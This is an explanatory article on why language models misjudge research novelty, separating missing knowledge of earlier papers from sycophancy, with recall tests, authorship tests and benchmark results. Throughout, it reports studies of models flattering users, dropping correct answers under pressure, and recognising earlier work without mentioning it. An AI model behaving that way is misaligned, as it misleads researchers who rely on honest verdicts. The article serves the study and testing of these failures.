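# Flattery and missing knowledge of earlier work in language models' novelty judgments

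## Two ways a model can wrongly call an idea new

Researchers ask large language models whether an idea is new before they commit months to it, and some peer reviewers use the same models to help write their reports. The model's answer, or novelty verdict, can be wrong in either direction. Calling an old idea new leads the researcher to repeat someone else's work, while making an open question sound answered may discourage the researcher from pursuing a good project. The first error has two main causes that produce the same verdict: the model may be flattering the user, or it may lack information about the earlier paper. The difference matters because a literature search can supply the missing paper but has no obvious effect on flattery.

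### The "Semantic Resonance" proposal

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals from 49 human experts with proposals from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of Claude's proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a method for telling when a language model is unsure of its answer. The model answers the same question several times under different prompts, then checks each pair of answers for consistency. A program draws the results as a "resonance graph", with answers as points and mutual support as links. It then computes a score from the shape of the graph and converts that score into an estimate of uncertainty.

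The proposal had passed an automated literature check before any person reviewed it. The software searched for related papers, kept the ten most relevant, and had a judge (a language model used to rate or compare ideas) compare each one with the proposal. A single match would have removed the proposal, but this check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of proposals. Three expert reviewers then each gave the idea 6 out of 10 for novelty, which the review form defined as notably different from existing work and probably enough for a new paper. One reviewer had searched for an earlier version and found none, and identified the graph as the part that seemed new.

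The proposal's "resonance graph" is the same as the "weighted adjacency matrix" that Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) described more than a year earlier in *Generating with Confidence*. Their method samples several responses to a question and scores the similarity of each pair. It then builds a graph with the responses as nodes and the scores as link weights, and computes uncertainty from that graph. One of their measures roughly counts the different meanings among the responses, and a higher count indicates greater uncertainty.

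*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), in which experts searched for the sources of model-written proposals, reported the match, and Lin and colleagues (2023) confirmed it. The proposal has the language model decide whether two answers agree, where Lin and colleagues use word overlap or a small classifier, and it summarises the graph differently. A generous referee might count those changes as a small contribution, but the method is the same.

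The automated check may have passed the idea because the search never returned the 2023 paper, or because the judge saw the paper but did not recognize the same procedure described in different words. Flattery explains little here, since the judge was not answering a researcher who hoped the idea was new.

### Missing knowledge

The 2023 paper is the answering paper for this proposal, meaning the earlier work that already contains the idea or answers the question. A preprint or a forum post counts as much as a journal article. Missing knowledge means that the model neither can recall the relevant earlier work nor has it in its context.

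Models first learn about papers from their training text, and they learn some better than others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list references on 24 topics and checked almost 9,000 of the results. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of scholarly works on the topic. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, recalled correctly had 2,419 citations; for the 405B version, about fifty times larger, the median was 806. The largest model in the study scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. A researcher asking whether an idea is new usually knows the famous papers in the field already and needs help with the obscure ones, which a model is least likely to remember.

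Training text also stops at a cutoff date. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026 and asked what each paper had done. Recall was high through November 2025 and then fell sharply. *PaperScorer* (2026) found a similar drop in GPT-5.5, whose recognition of papers tracked its December 2025 cutoff.

For work published after its training cutoff, a model depends on retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model before it judges. Retrieval is an imperfect substitute for memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models with search got 92.7% of bibliographic details right for popular papers but 65.0% for papers published after the cutoff.

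A recall test measures what a model remembers by asking it, without documents or search, which work answers the question.

### Flattery

Flattery, which the research literature calls sycophancy, is a shift in the verdict towards what the user would like to hear when the idea and the evidence have not changed. A single favourable verdict cannot establish flattery, because it cannot show a shift. Agreement by itself is not evidence of flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. By that standard, a model that calls a new idea new is not being sycophantic, even if the user hoped for that verdict.

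Praising an idea is different from wrongly calling it new. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, distinguish unwarranted praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer to match the user's position. A model may call an idea brilliant and still name the earlier paper that proposed it, in which case the researcher can ignore the praise and read the paper.

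The usual explanation for models' tendency to agree is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a model has learned from text. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the danger mathematically. If the comparisons favour answers that accept the user's premises, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and further optimisation can strengthen the language model's tendency to agree.

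The human preference for agreement looks weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of such comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can also inherit the habit of agreeing from the models that generated its training examples, even when the examples have nothing to do with agreement. Inappropriate agreement also rose by about 7 points across 14 models when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question.

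These experiments measured agreement in general and did not test novelty verdicts, so they give a reason to suspect flattery in those verdicts but do not show it. An authorship test checks for it directly by presenting the model with the same idea, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the two verdicts.

### Study status and novelty grade

"Is this new?" can be a question about study status or about a novelty grade. Study status is whether earlier work has already answered the question (studied) or not (open). A novelty grade is a score for how much the idea adds to earlier work, such as a score on the 1-to-10 scale that the reviewers of the "Semantic Resonance" proposal used. An open question can deserve a low grade. For example, a well-known prompting trick may be untried on a particular dataset, with little reason to try it. A model can correctly report that nobody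 has run that experiment and still wrongly give it a 9. It can also give a modest, sensible-looking grade to an idea that someone published in full two years ago.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, compared two judgments by six frontier systems: the probability that earlier work had answered a question, and a novelty grade. He took 40 studied questions, mostly from machine learning, and made an open version of each by changing one or two core parts. The systems received both versions with the same four loosely related papers, and never with the paper that answered the studied question. For a randomly chosen pair of one studied and one open question, the stated probability put the two in the right order 84% of the time on average, and the novelty grade did so 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

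The novelty grades seem to depend on which papers are in the reference list. For questions that had already been studied, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave an average grade of 1.10 out of 5 when the list included the paper that answered the question and 3.42 when it did not, even though the questions were the same. A model's novelty score therefore largely reflects the reference list, and it would be better to ask separately whether the question has already been studied.

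### Three chances to fail

For an idea that earlier work does contain, a correct report depends on three things in a row:

chance that the model reports the earlier work = chance that the answering paper is available to it × chance that it recognises the match × chance that it says so

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. "Available" means in the model's memory or in the documents supplied. The first two factors follow Gupta and Pruthi's distinction between finding a source and judging its similarity to the proposal. The third covers cases where what a model writes differs from what it judged. A vague remark that someone has probably done this before does not count as a report, since it may be a lucky guess.

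Missing knowledge lowers the first factor, while flattery mainly affects the other two. A user's obvious hope that an idea is new cannot remove an earlier paper from the model's memory or the prompt, but it could influence which queries the model writes when it runs its own search.

Research on the internals of small models gives some support for placing flattery at both later steps. Chen and colleagues took multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly once the user had stated a wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the computation around layer 12 of the network, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. The opinion therefore influenced the computation before the model chose an answer, which resembles a failure to recognise a match. When the user merely objected ("Are you sure?"), a largely different set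 of components suppressed the correct answer that the model had already given, which is closer to recognising a match and not saying so. Whether the large models of late 2026 behave this way when they judge research ideas is untested.

To examine these factors in current systems, Zyskind compared a model's forced YES-or-NO judgment on whether a question had been studied, a rough gauge of recognition, with its ordinary written answer. When given the answering paper, GPT-6 Astra got all 40 studied questions right in both forms. He then removed the paper. On the 26 questions where Astra had named the paper in a recall test, it judged 92% to be studied, but its ordinary answers said so plainly for only 62%. On the other 14, the figures were 21% and 14%. Most of the failures on those 14 questions come from the first factor. The drop from 92% to 62% comes from the third. Since that drop occurred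 in reply to an ordinary request to check the literature, silence about earlier work is not necessarily flattery.

Forced judgments are an imperfect measure of whether a model recognizes earlier work. On the questions whose absent papers it remembered, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned prior study in 89% of ordinary answers, but judged only 68% of the questions to have been studied when forced to choose. If forced judgments measured recognition perfectly, the second figure would be at least as high as the first.

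For open questions, the same comparison gives the reporting gap, which is the share of questions a model judges open when forced to choose minus the share it plainly calls open in an ordinary answer. This gap measures the opposite error, in which the model makes new work sound old.

An example with invented numbers shows why the factors need separate attention. Suppose 100 researchers each bring a model an already published idea and present it as their own. Without search, the model has the earlier paper available in 30% of cases. It recognises 80% of the matches available to it and mentions half of those it recognises. Search raises the 30% to 90% but doesn't change the other two rates.

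| Out of 100 studied ideas (invented numbers) | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answering paper available | 30 | 90 |
| Match recognised | 24 | 72 |
| Earlier work reported | 12 | 36 |
| Unreported: paper unavailable | 70 | 10 |
| Unreported: match not recognised | 6 | 18 |
| Unreported: recognised but not said | 12 | 36 |

Search triples the number of correct reports, but 64 researchers are still not told about the earlier work. It also triples the number of cases in which the model recognises the match but does not report it, from 12 to 36, because the model now recognises more matches. Even a perfect search would raise the number of correct reports only to 40.

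Now suppose that the same model, when the same ideas are presented as a stranger's, recognises 90% of the available matches and mentions 90% of those. This would yield about 24 reports without a search and about 73 with one.

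## Testing whether the model knows the earlier work

When a model calls an idea new, the researcher usually cannot tell whether the model is flattering them or does not know of an earlier paper containing the idea, because nobody has established whether such a paper exists. The test for missing knowledge avoids this problem by using ideas that other people have already published. The tester has the earlier paper and decides when to show it to the model.

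### The four steps

First, the tester collects published ideas, preferably from the field and years that matter to the researcher, and writes each one as a question or short proposal, without the paper's title or any names coined in it. For the graph method of Lin and colleagues, the tester could ask whether anyone has estimated a language model's uncertainty from the similarities among several of its answers.

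The recall test comes second, in a fresh session with search switched off. The tester asks which work answers the question and compares the reply with the known title and authors. An invented reference counts as a failure. A model may be able to describe a paper from its title but fail to name it from a description of the idea. Only the ability to name the paper from the idea helps someone who has never heard of it.

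Third, the tester opens another fresh session and asks for a verdict without including the answering paper. The forced YES-or-NO question that Zyskind used suits this step because a model that answers YES must also name the earlier work, which helps to distinguish recognition from a lucky guess.

Fourth, the tester repeats the request in a new session with the answering paper added. Everything else, including the wording, should stay the same. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that a small prompt change could alter a model's verdict on more than half of the same pairs of ideas. The request should also not hint at whose idea it is or what answer that person hopes for.

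If the model fails the recall test and changes its verdict from "new" to "studied" only when shown the earlier paper, missing knowledge is the natural explanation. Other combinations of results suggest other explanations.

| Recall test | Verdict without the paper | Verdict with the paper | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | New | Studied | Missing knowledge |
| Succeeds | New | Studied | The model can name the paper but did not use it in the verdict |
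| Either | New | New | The model missed the match or did not report it, or the tester chose the wrong paper |
| Fails | Studied | Studied | A guess, knowledge of some other paper, or a habit of calling everything studied |
| Succeeds | Studied | Studied | The model knows the earlier work |

In the third step, testers often supply a few related papers that do not answer the question, so that the inputs for the two verdicts differ by a single document. The model may then rely on those papers instead of what it remembers. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which adding related abstracts turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one of them, the model without papers had correctly described an idea as "a broad composition of known components". After reading the abstracts, it concluded that the idea appeared novel relative to them. The researchers picked these cases because they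 had gone wrong, so the cases show that the problem occurs but not how often. A tester can check for it by running the third step both with and without related papers.

Some prompts explicitly tell the model to set aside what it remembers. One that appears in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a study of models as judges of novelty, tells the model to rely only on the supplied papers and assume no prior knowledge of the idea. This rule is reasonable for comparing models on a fixed reading list, but a researcher checking a real idea should delete it, because the model may remember a paper the researcher needs.

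The recall test also depends on correctly identifying the paper that answers each question. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, took 160 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in which, according to an automated reading of the reviews, a reviewer had traced a contribution to earlier work. Without any papers to read, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named that earlier work as its first answer for at most one of the 160. The answer key was poor, so this score is weak evidence that the model didn't know the papers, which had come out years before its training ended. Human annotators checked 100 such cases and judged 59 of the disputes genuine and 67 of the papers correctly identified, but only 40 cases met both conditions. A reviewer's complaint also tends to concern one contribution among several. A recall test needs a question that one identifiable paper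 plainly answers.

### Gupta and Pruthi's copied proposals

Gupta and Pruthi ran an early version of the third and fourth steps on models that are now well out of date. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The first of its two studies was the expert search that found the source of "Semantic Resonance".

In that study, 13 experts read 50 model-written research documents and were told to presume copying and look for the source. Thirty-six of the documents were new output from the proposal-writing system of Si and colleagues, and 14 were showcased examples from earlier publications. Gupta and Pruthi report that a document often took an expert more than an hour. The experts scored similarity from 1 to 5, with a 4 or 5 meaning substantial borrowing or a one-to-one match of methods. The researchers who wrote the suspected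 source papers then reviewed the claims and confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including unconfirmed claims, the figure was 36%.

The 24% figure is uncertain. The source authors cut the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%, so the experts' first readings were often too harsh. One of the paper's peer reviewers also objected to the lack of human-written documents for comparison. Gupta and Pruthi responded with a rough baseline from old conference reviews, in which reviewers complained of comparable copying in 0.8% to 6.3% of human papers, depending on the conference. This comparison is weak because nobody had told those reviewers to look for copying. Gupta and Pruthi call 24% a lower bound, arguing that more experts would have found more sources. Experts do miss papers, but an instruction to presume copying pushes the estimate up.

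Their second study comes closer to testing for missing knowledge. GPT-4o wrote 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one existing paper, and two models tried to detect the copying under different conditions.

| Copied proposals detected | Source shown | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 1.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Claude detected the copying 88.8% of the time when it had both texts, but only 1.3% of the time without the source. This drop is a very clear case of missing knowledge. The roughly 11% of cases that Claude missed with both texts are a different kind of failure, since it had the source paper.

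The table also allows a rough estimate of how often the search found the source. If a model detects copying only by finding the source and then recognising it, then:

share detected with search = share of sources found × share recognised when shown

For Claude, 51.3 divided by 88.8 gives about 58%. For GPT-4o, 68.5 divided by 89.0 gives about 77%.

This calculation assumes that a model recognises the source as well among other search results as when the source is the only paper shown, and that it never detects copying when the search misses the source. The second assumption is nearly true of Claude but clearly false of GPT-4o, which flagged almost a third of the proposals when shown no source. If each model instead flags copies whose source the search missed at the same rate as it does from memory, GPT-4o's result becomes 0.685 = 0.890*f* + 0.327(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of sources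 found. This gives an *f* of about 64%. The same correction lowers Claude's share only from 58% to 57%, so most of GPT-4o's apparent advantage at finding papers disappears.

GPT-4o's score of 32.7% is hard to interpret. The model may have memorized the source papers, detected signs of its own writing, or simply tended to answer "copied". Gupta and Pruthi's data cannot separate these explanations because all 480 proposals were copies. The experiment therefore did not measure false alarms, and a detector that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%.

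The estimates of 58% and 77% may also make search look better than it is. Gupta and Pruthi chose their sources from papers they had already found through Semantic Scholar, the database behind the search condition, so the database contained every source. Retrieval has improved since. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which the best entry, searching 100,000 papers, placed on average 85.4% of a document's sources in its top ten results. However, the contestants searched with whole generated papers, which give a search engine far more text to match than a short proposal does.

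### Adding ideas that are still open

Liu and colleagues ran the half of the experiment that Gupta and Pruthi left out. They took 95 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each as four new-looking proposals, ranging from a light change of voice to a thorough disguise. They then ran automated novelty checks on the 380 proposals against a small pool of related papers, first with the source paper in the pool and then without it. All the source papers appeared after March 2026, and the judging model, again Sonnet 4.6, had a training cutoff in January. With the source removed, the model could not read it and almost certainly could not recall it, so Liu and colleagues did not need a recall test.

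The check designed by Si and colleagues rejected all 380 disguised papers when the source was present, and it named the right source for 379 of them. It still rejected 359 of them after the source was removed, so the perfect detection rate is very weak evidence that the check recognized the earlier work. The same design, in which a single claimed match is enough for rejection, rejected almost nothing in 2024, with an older model and a live search.

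Other checks did much better. The one in CoI-Agent, an automated research system, rejected 368 proposals with the source present and 31 without it. Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. It rejected 367 proposals with the source present and 18 without it.

The study also measured false alarms on 400 model-written ideas that, according to an AI labeller, had no precedent in the pool and at least partly matched something researchers published later. The check from Si and colleagues rejected 96% of them, CoI-Agent's 3.8% and ClaimNov 1.5%. The labels are noisy, since human annotators who reviewed 45 of the ideas confirmed only 28 as new relative to the pool. The check from Si and colleagues still rejected 24 of those 28, so labelling errors do not explain its high false-alarm rate.

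Anyone running the four steps should therefore mix in some open questions. Without them, a model that calls everything studied looks perfectly informed.

### Withholding the paper from current models

Zyskind tested the effect of leaving out the paper that answers a question. He first asked about 40 questions that had already been studied, providing the paper that answered each one and three others on the same topic. He then replaced the answering paper with another on that topic and asked again.

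With the answering paper supplied, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 98% of the questions studied, almost matching GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. Without it, Astra's share fell to 68% and Sonnet's to 55%. Recall accounts for much of the difference:

| Judged studied, answering paper absent | Paper recalled | Paper not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% of 26 questions | 21% of 14 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68% of 28 questions | 25% of 12 questions |

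Astra wrongly judged 13 of the 40 questions unstudied, and in 11 of those cases it had failed to name the paper. This is close to what missing knowledge alone would produce. Astra recognised every paper it had failed to name when Zyskind supplied it, so the difficulty of matching those papers to the questions cannot alone explain the gap.

Sonnet 5.5 wrongly judged 18 questions unstudied, and for nine of them it had named the answering paper in the recall test. Those nine belong in the second row of the table of outcomes, where the model had the knowledge but its verdict did not reflect it. The topical papers may have kept the model from using the one it remembered, as in the cases that Sternlicht and colleagues describe. A run with no papers would help show whether this happened.

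The groups are small, so the exact percentages could easily move by ten points or more in a bigger sample. Astra's 95% intervals (Wilson's method) are 76% to 98% on the recalled papers and 8% to 48% on the others, so it is safe to say that recall makes a large difference for Astra. Sonnet's intervals, 49% to 82% and 9% to 53%, overlap slightly.

### How much a "not studied" verdict is worth

Bayes' rule turns these rates into something a researcher can use. Suppose that before asking the model, the researcher thinks the idea is as likely to be open as studied. After a "not studied" verdict, the chance that it really is open is:

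chance open = share of open questions judged open ÷ (share of open questions judged open + share of studied questions judged open)

Given only topical papers, Astra correctly judged 95% of Zyskind's open questions to be open. It wrongly said "not studied" for 8% of the studied questions whose paper it could recall, and for 79% of those whose paper it could not. If open and studied questions are equally common, the chance that a "not studied" answer is right is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.08), or about 92%, when Astra can recall the papers on the studied questions, and 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.79), or about 55%, when it cannot.

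| Chance that the idea is open after a "not studied" verdict, from even odds | Model would have recalled the paper | Model would not have recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 73% | 53% |

Sonnet's figures are based on it judging 85% of open questions to be open. For both models, if the model would not have recalled the paper that answers a question, its verdict barely changes the researcher's initial estimate of 50%.

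This result holds despite the small samples. With the 95% held fixed, putting the ends of the intervals into the formula gives a range of 80% to 98% for Astra's 92%, and 51% to 64% for its 55%. The starting odds matter more. In a field where four out of five ideas have already been done, an idea that Astra calls "not studied" has about a 75% chance of being open if the model would have recalled the paper, and about a 23% chance if it would not have.

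The researcher does not know which column applies, because they cannot test recall of a paper they have never heard of. They can, however, run the recall test on 30 or 40 known papers of the same kind and use the success rate as an estimate. Astra recalled 26 of Zyskind's 40 papers, or 65%. At that recall rate, its overall error rate on the studied questions was about 33%, and a "not studied" verdict raises the probability that a question is unstudied from 50% to about 75%. If the model recalled only a fifth of the papers in some narrow specialism, and the other rates stayed the same, the verdict would raise that probability to only about 59%. Recall is essentially zero for work published after the training cutoff, so the 55% figure applies there if the model cannot search.

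A "studied" verdict needs less arithmetic. If the model names a paper, the researcher can read it.

### When the model remembers the paper it is judging

A model's knowledge of later papers can also make a novelty test inaccurate. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced RINoBench, a benchmark that gives a model a research idea with its related works, asks it to grade the idea's novelty, and compares that grade with the one from human reviewers. The ideas come from ICLR submissions of 2022 and 2023. They may have been new when the reviewers saw them, but the training data of a 2026 model may include the resulting papers. If the model correctly reports that someone has already done the work, the benchmark counts its answer as an error.

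Zyskind checked for this with a version of the recall test. He showed six current systems 150 of the ideas, 30 at each grade, and asked them to name any work that answered the question, with its title and authors. The systems were given no papers and could not search. An idea counted as recognised if a system named a work that was missing from the idea's own references and dated from the submission year or later. The systems recognised 72% of the ideas with the top grade and 33% of those with the lowest.

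In ordinary answers, the systems labeled 58% of the top-graded ideas as already studied, against 28% of the lowest-graded ones, the reverse of what a test of novelty should produce. A likely reason is that papers reviewers admired later attracted more readers and citations, and models recall well-cited papers more reliably. Zyskind had set the date in the prompts to the original submission deadline, but this evidently did not keep later work from influencing the answers.

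The check can count a different paper, or a wrongly named one, as recognition of the submission. The systems' novelty grades separated high-rated from low-rated ideas almost equally well whether or not the ideas were recognised. Recognition is a greater danger for a predictor trained on a model's outputs or internal activity, since it could learn to use familiarity as a sign of a high grade. The problem is also greater with newer models, as the check flagged 55% of the ideas for the six current systems but 13% for four older open-weight models.

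Benchmark designers can avoid most of this by using papers that came out after the model's training. Zyskind built a separate set of 40 open questions from conference papers with no public version before July 2026, and Liu and colleagues set their limit at March. Such sets become outdated as soon as someone tests a model with a later cutoff, so Liu and colleagues released scripts for rebuilding theirs. For an older benchmark, the recall test can filter out ideas whose source paper the model can name, because its verdicts on those ideas don't show how it would judge new ones.

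## Testing whether the model is flattering the user

A model that can recall the earlier paper may still call an idea new to flatter the user. To detect this, a tester has to vary what the model is told about the user while keeping the idea and the papers the same. The authorship test changes only the stated author.

### Running an authorship test

The tester needs ideas that published work plainly answers, such as those collected for a recall test. For each idea, the tester writes one request containing the idea, a few papers and a question about whether the idea has already been studied, then makes two copies that differ in a single sentence. One copy says "I came up with this idea" and the other says "A researcher I have never met came up with this idea." Every other word stays the same because Sternlicht and colleagues showed that rewording alone can reverse a verdict.

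*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) gives a similar rule for testing a chatbot's judgment of laboratory results: change exactly one fact, and use a new conversation for each version. Lavinda's small pilot shows that the rule is easy to break. Three of its five altered cases changed something besides the intended error, and one of them gained a claim about the sample's purity.

If the chatbot keeps information about the user between sessions, the tester should switch that memory off as well as starting fresh sessions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people, then had five models give personal advice with and without that history. Adding a stored profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference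 for GPT 5.1.

The papers in the request should include the one that answers the question. Otherwise, a model that doesn't know that paper may call the idea new in both copies of the request, whatever the user hopes. The tester could then wrongly take the matching verdicts as a sign that the model isn't flattering the user.

Verdicts also vary from run to run, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of flattery. Changes that mostly favor the user are stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester tries 40 studied ideas. The model calls nine of them new only when they are the user's, calls one new only when it is the stranger's, and gives the other 30 the same verdict both times. Random variation would split the ten changes at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. Authorship has an estimated effect of eight ideas in 40, or 20 percentage points. If the ten changes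 had split evenly, the model would look unstable but not flattering.

Adding a third copy that mentions no author shows whether the model is being generous to users or harsh to strangers. The tester should also collect a forced YES or NO and an ordinary written answer in separate sessions, because a model might give everyone the same forced verdict but still leave the earlier paper out of its written reply to a hopeful author.

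### Variants of the test

The sentence that changes can express more than ownership.

| What changes | Example | What a shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | "I came up with this" or "A stranger came up with this" | The model favours the user's own work |
| Hope | No stated hope, or "I would love this to be new" | The verdict follows the user's wishes |
| Opposite hope | "I hope this is new" or "I hope to show this is old" | The verdict follows wishes in both directions |
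| Belief | "I believe this is new" or "A colleague believes this is new" | The user's opinion gets extra weight |
| Task | A request for feedback or for a grade | The model is gentler in conversation |
| Audience | The user or only a private grader will see the answer | Agreement depends on who reads it |

The clearest evidence of flattery is a model judging an idea more novel when the user says the idea is theirs or that they hope it is new, because neither statement reveals much about whether earlier work exists. A change is harder to interpret when the user says they believe the idea is new. They may have searched the literature, so the model may be reasonable to become slightly more confident.

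The test goes back to experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked AI assistants for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and added a sentence in which the user said they had or hadn't written the text, or that they liked or disliked it. Feedback tended to be more positive when the user said they liked the text or had written it. The experiments measured how positive the feedback was, not whether the assistants said earlier work existed.

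A more recent experiment comes close to the ownership variant. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They asked seven models to comment on the narrator as a third party, then sent each model the same posts as messages from the user. GPT-5 found the narrator at fault in 143 posts in the third-party version. It dropped that judgment in 58 of those (40.6%) when it replied to the narrator directly, and became harsher in only 2 of the other 57. The seven models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their criticism.

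This design has a flaw that testers should fix if they reuse it. The third-party version asked the model to evaluate the narrator, while the user's version contained only the post. The model may therefore have criticized the user less partly because it wasn't asked for a judgment.

Li and colleagues also told the models about the user's recent mood. This widened the gap for most models, including by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the dispute posts. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. A tester who varies only the user's excitement could miss a stronger trigger, such as a student saying that their failing thesis depends on the idea.

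*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that stating a belief with "I believe" produced substantially more agreement with wrong answers than "They believe", whatever expertise the user claimed. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models were more sycophantic when the exchange looked like conversational feedback than when it looked like an evaluation. In their own experiment with 2,400 requests for relationship advice, Choi and colleagues found that rephrasing a statement as a question or a command had no systematic effect.

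Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the audience variant by giving four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a user's mistaken belief. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The mistaken belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases, which is hard to explain if the models were seeking the user's approval. However, in both cases they also told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed much of the incentive to please. A researcher asking for feedback on an idea rarely gives that instruction.

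### No authorship test on novelty so far

Searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no experiment that ran an authorship test on novelty verdicts. Sternlicht and colleagues varied six aspects of how models judge novelty, but not whose idea it was. The nearest work on research papers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), found that the author's identity had minimal effect on model-written reviews. That author was not the person talking to the model, so the result concerns bias towards certain authors and provides little evidence about whether models flatter users.

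The same study found that the models gave inflated scores and failed to detect errors. An authorship test would miss this inflation because it detects only differences between how a model treats the user's ideas and a stranger's. A model that calls everyone's old ideas new would pass. The tester can catch such a model by checking its verdicts on the stranger's ideas against the known answers.

Current models probably still flatter users to some extent. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every language model tested gave users more points for their position than against it, and the study found no significant increase or decrease in this imbalance among models released since 2024.

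### MUSE: yielding when certain and when uncertain

A model that is unsure of its answer may adopt the user's suggestion because it treats the suggestion as a clue. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation) to distinguish this from flattery.

MUSE first measures uncertainty by asking the same ten-option question many times, 100 times for each of six open models and 50 times for GPT-5.4. If *p*(*a*) is the share of answers that choose option *a*, the model's uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

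*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

When every answer agrees, *H* is 0. A 90–10 split between two options gives about 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit.

The model then gets the question with only four options, the correct one and three random wrong ones, and picks one. The next message adds a fifth option, also wrong, and the model must choose between that and its first answer. The switch rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the new option. Guo and colleagues call switching at *H* = 0 "pure sycophancy" and switching at *H* above 0 "uncertainty-driven conformity".

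| Switch rate | Seven-model average, *H* = 0 | Seven-model average, *H* > 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* = 0 | GPT-5.4, *H* > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty makes models more likely to switch, most of all in economics. But models were seldom uncertain about the economics questions, so excluding the uncertain cases lowers the average switch rate only from 12.6% to 10.1%. GPT-5.4 was uncertain on about a tenth of its 300 economics questions, so its 21.9% figure is based on roughly 30 questions. In diagnosis, uncertainty made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4 switched.

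Other experiments connect weak knowledge with giving in to the user. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy under Pressure*, tested models on an easier and a harder set of science questions. Under misleading feedback, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave up 2.9% of its correct answers on the easier set and 58.5% on the harder one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern with moral judgments in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user's contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's earlier answers had been almost evenly split than when they had all agreed.

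The MUSE experiment does not fully support the term "pure sycophancy". In the main runs, the second message only asked the model to consider an alternative, and the user expressed no opinion or wish. MUSE also lacks a control in which the model simply answers again. Huang and Zhang ran such a control by deleting the user's objection from the conversation, and found that some models still changed a fair number of answers.

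The random choice of options can also inflate MUSE's measure of sycophancy. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 repetitions, the later suggestion will match that answer one time in nine. A model that switches to it is returning to its own view, but MUSE would count the switch as pure sycophancy, and the published procedure does not appear to exclude such cases. If a model were consistently wrong on half of the questions, this alone could raise its switch rate by up to about 6 percentage points.

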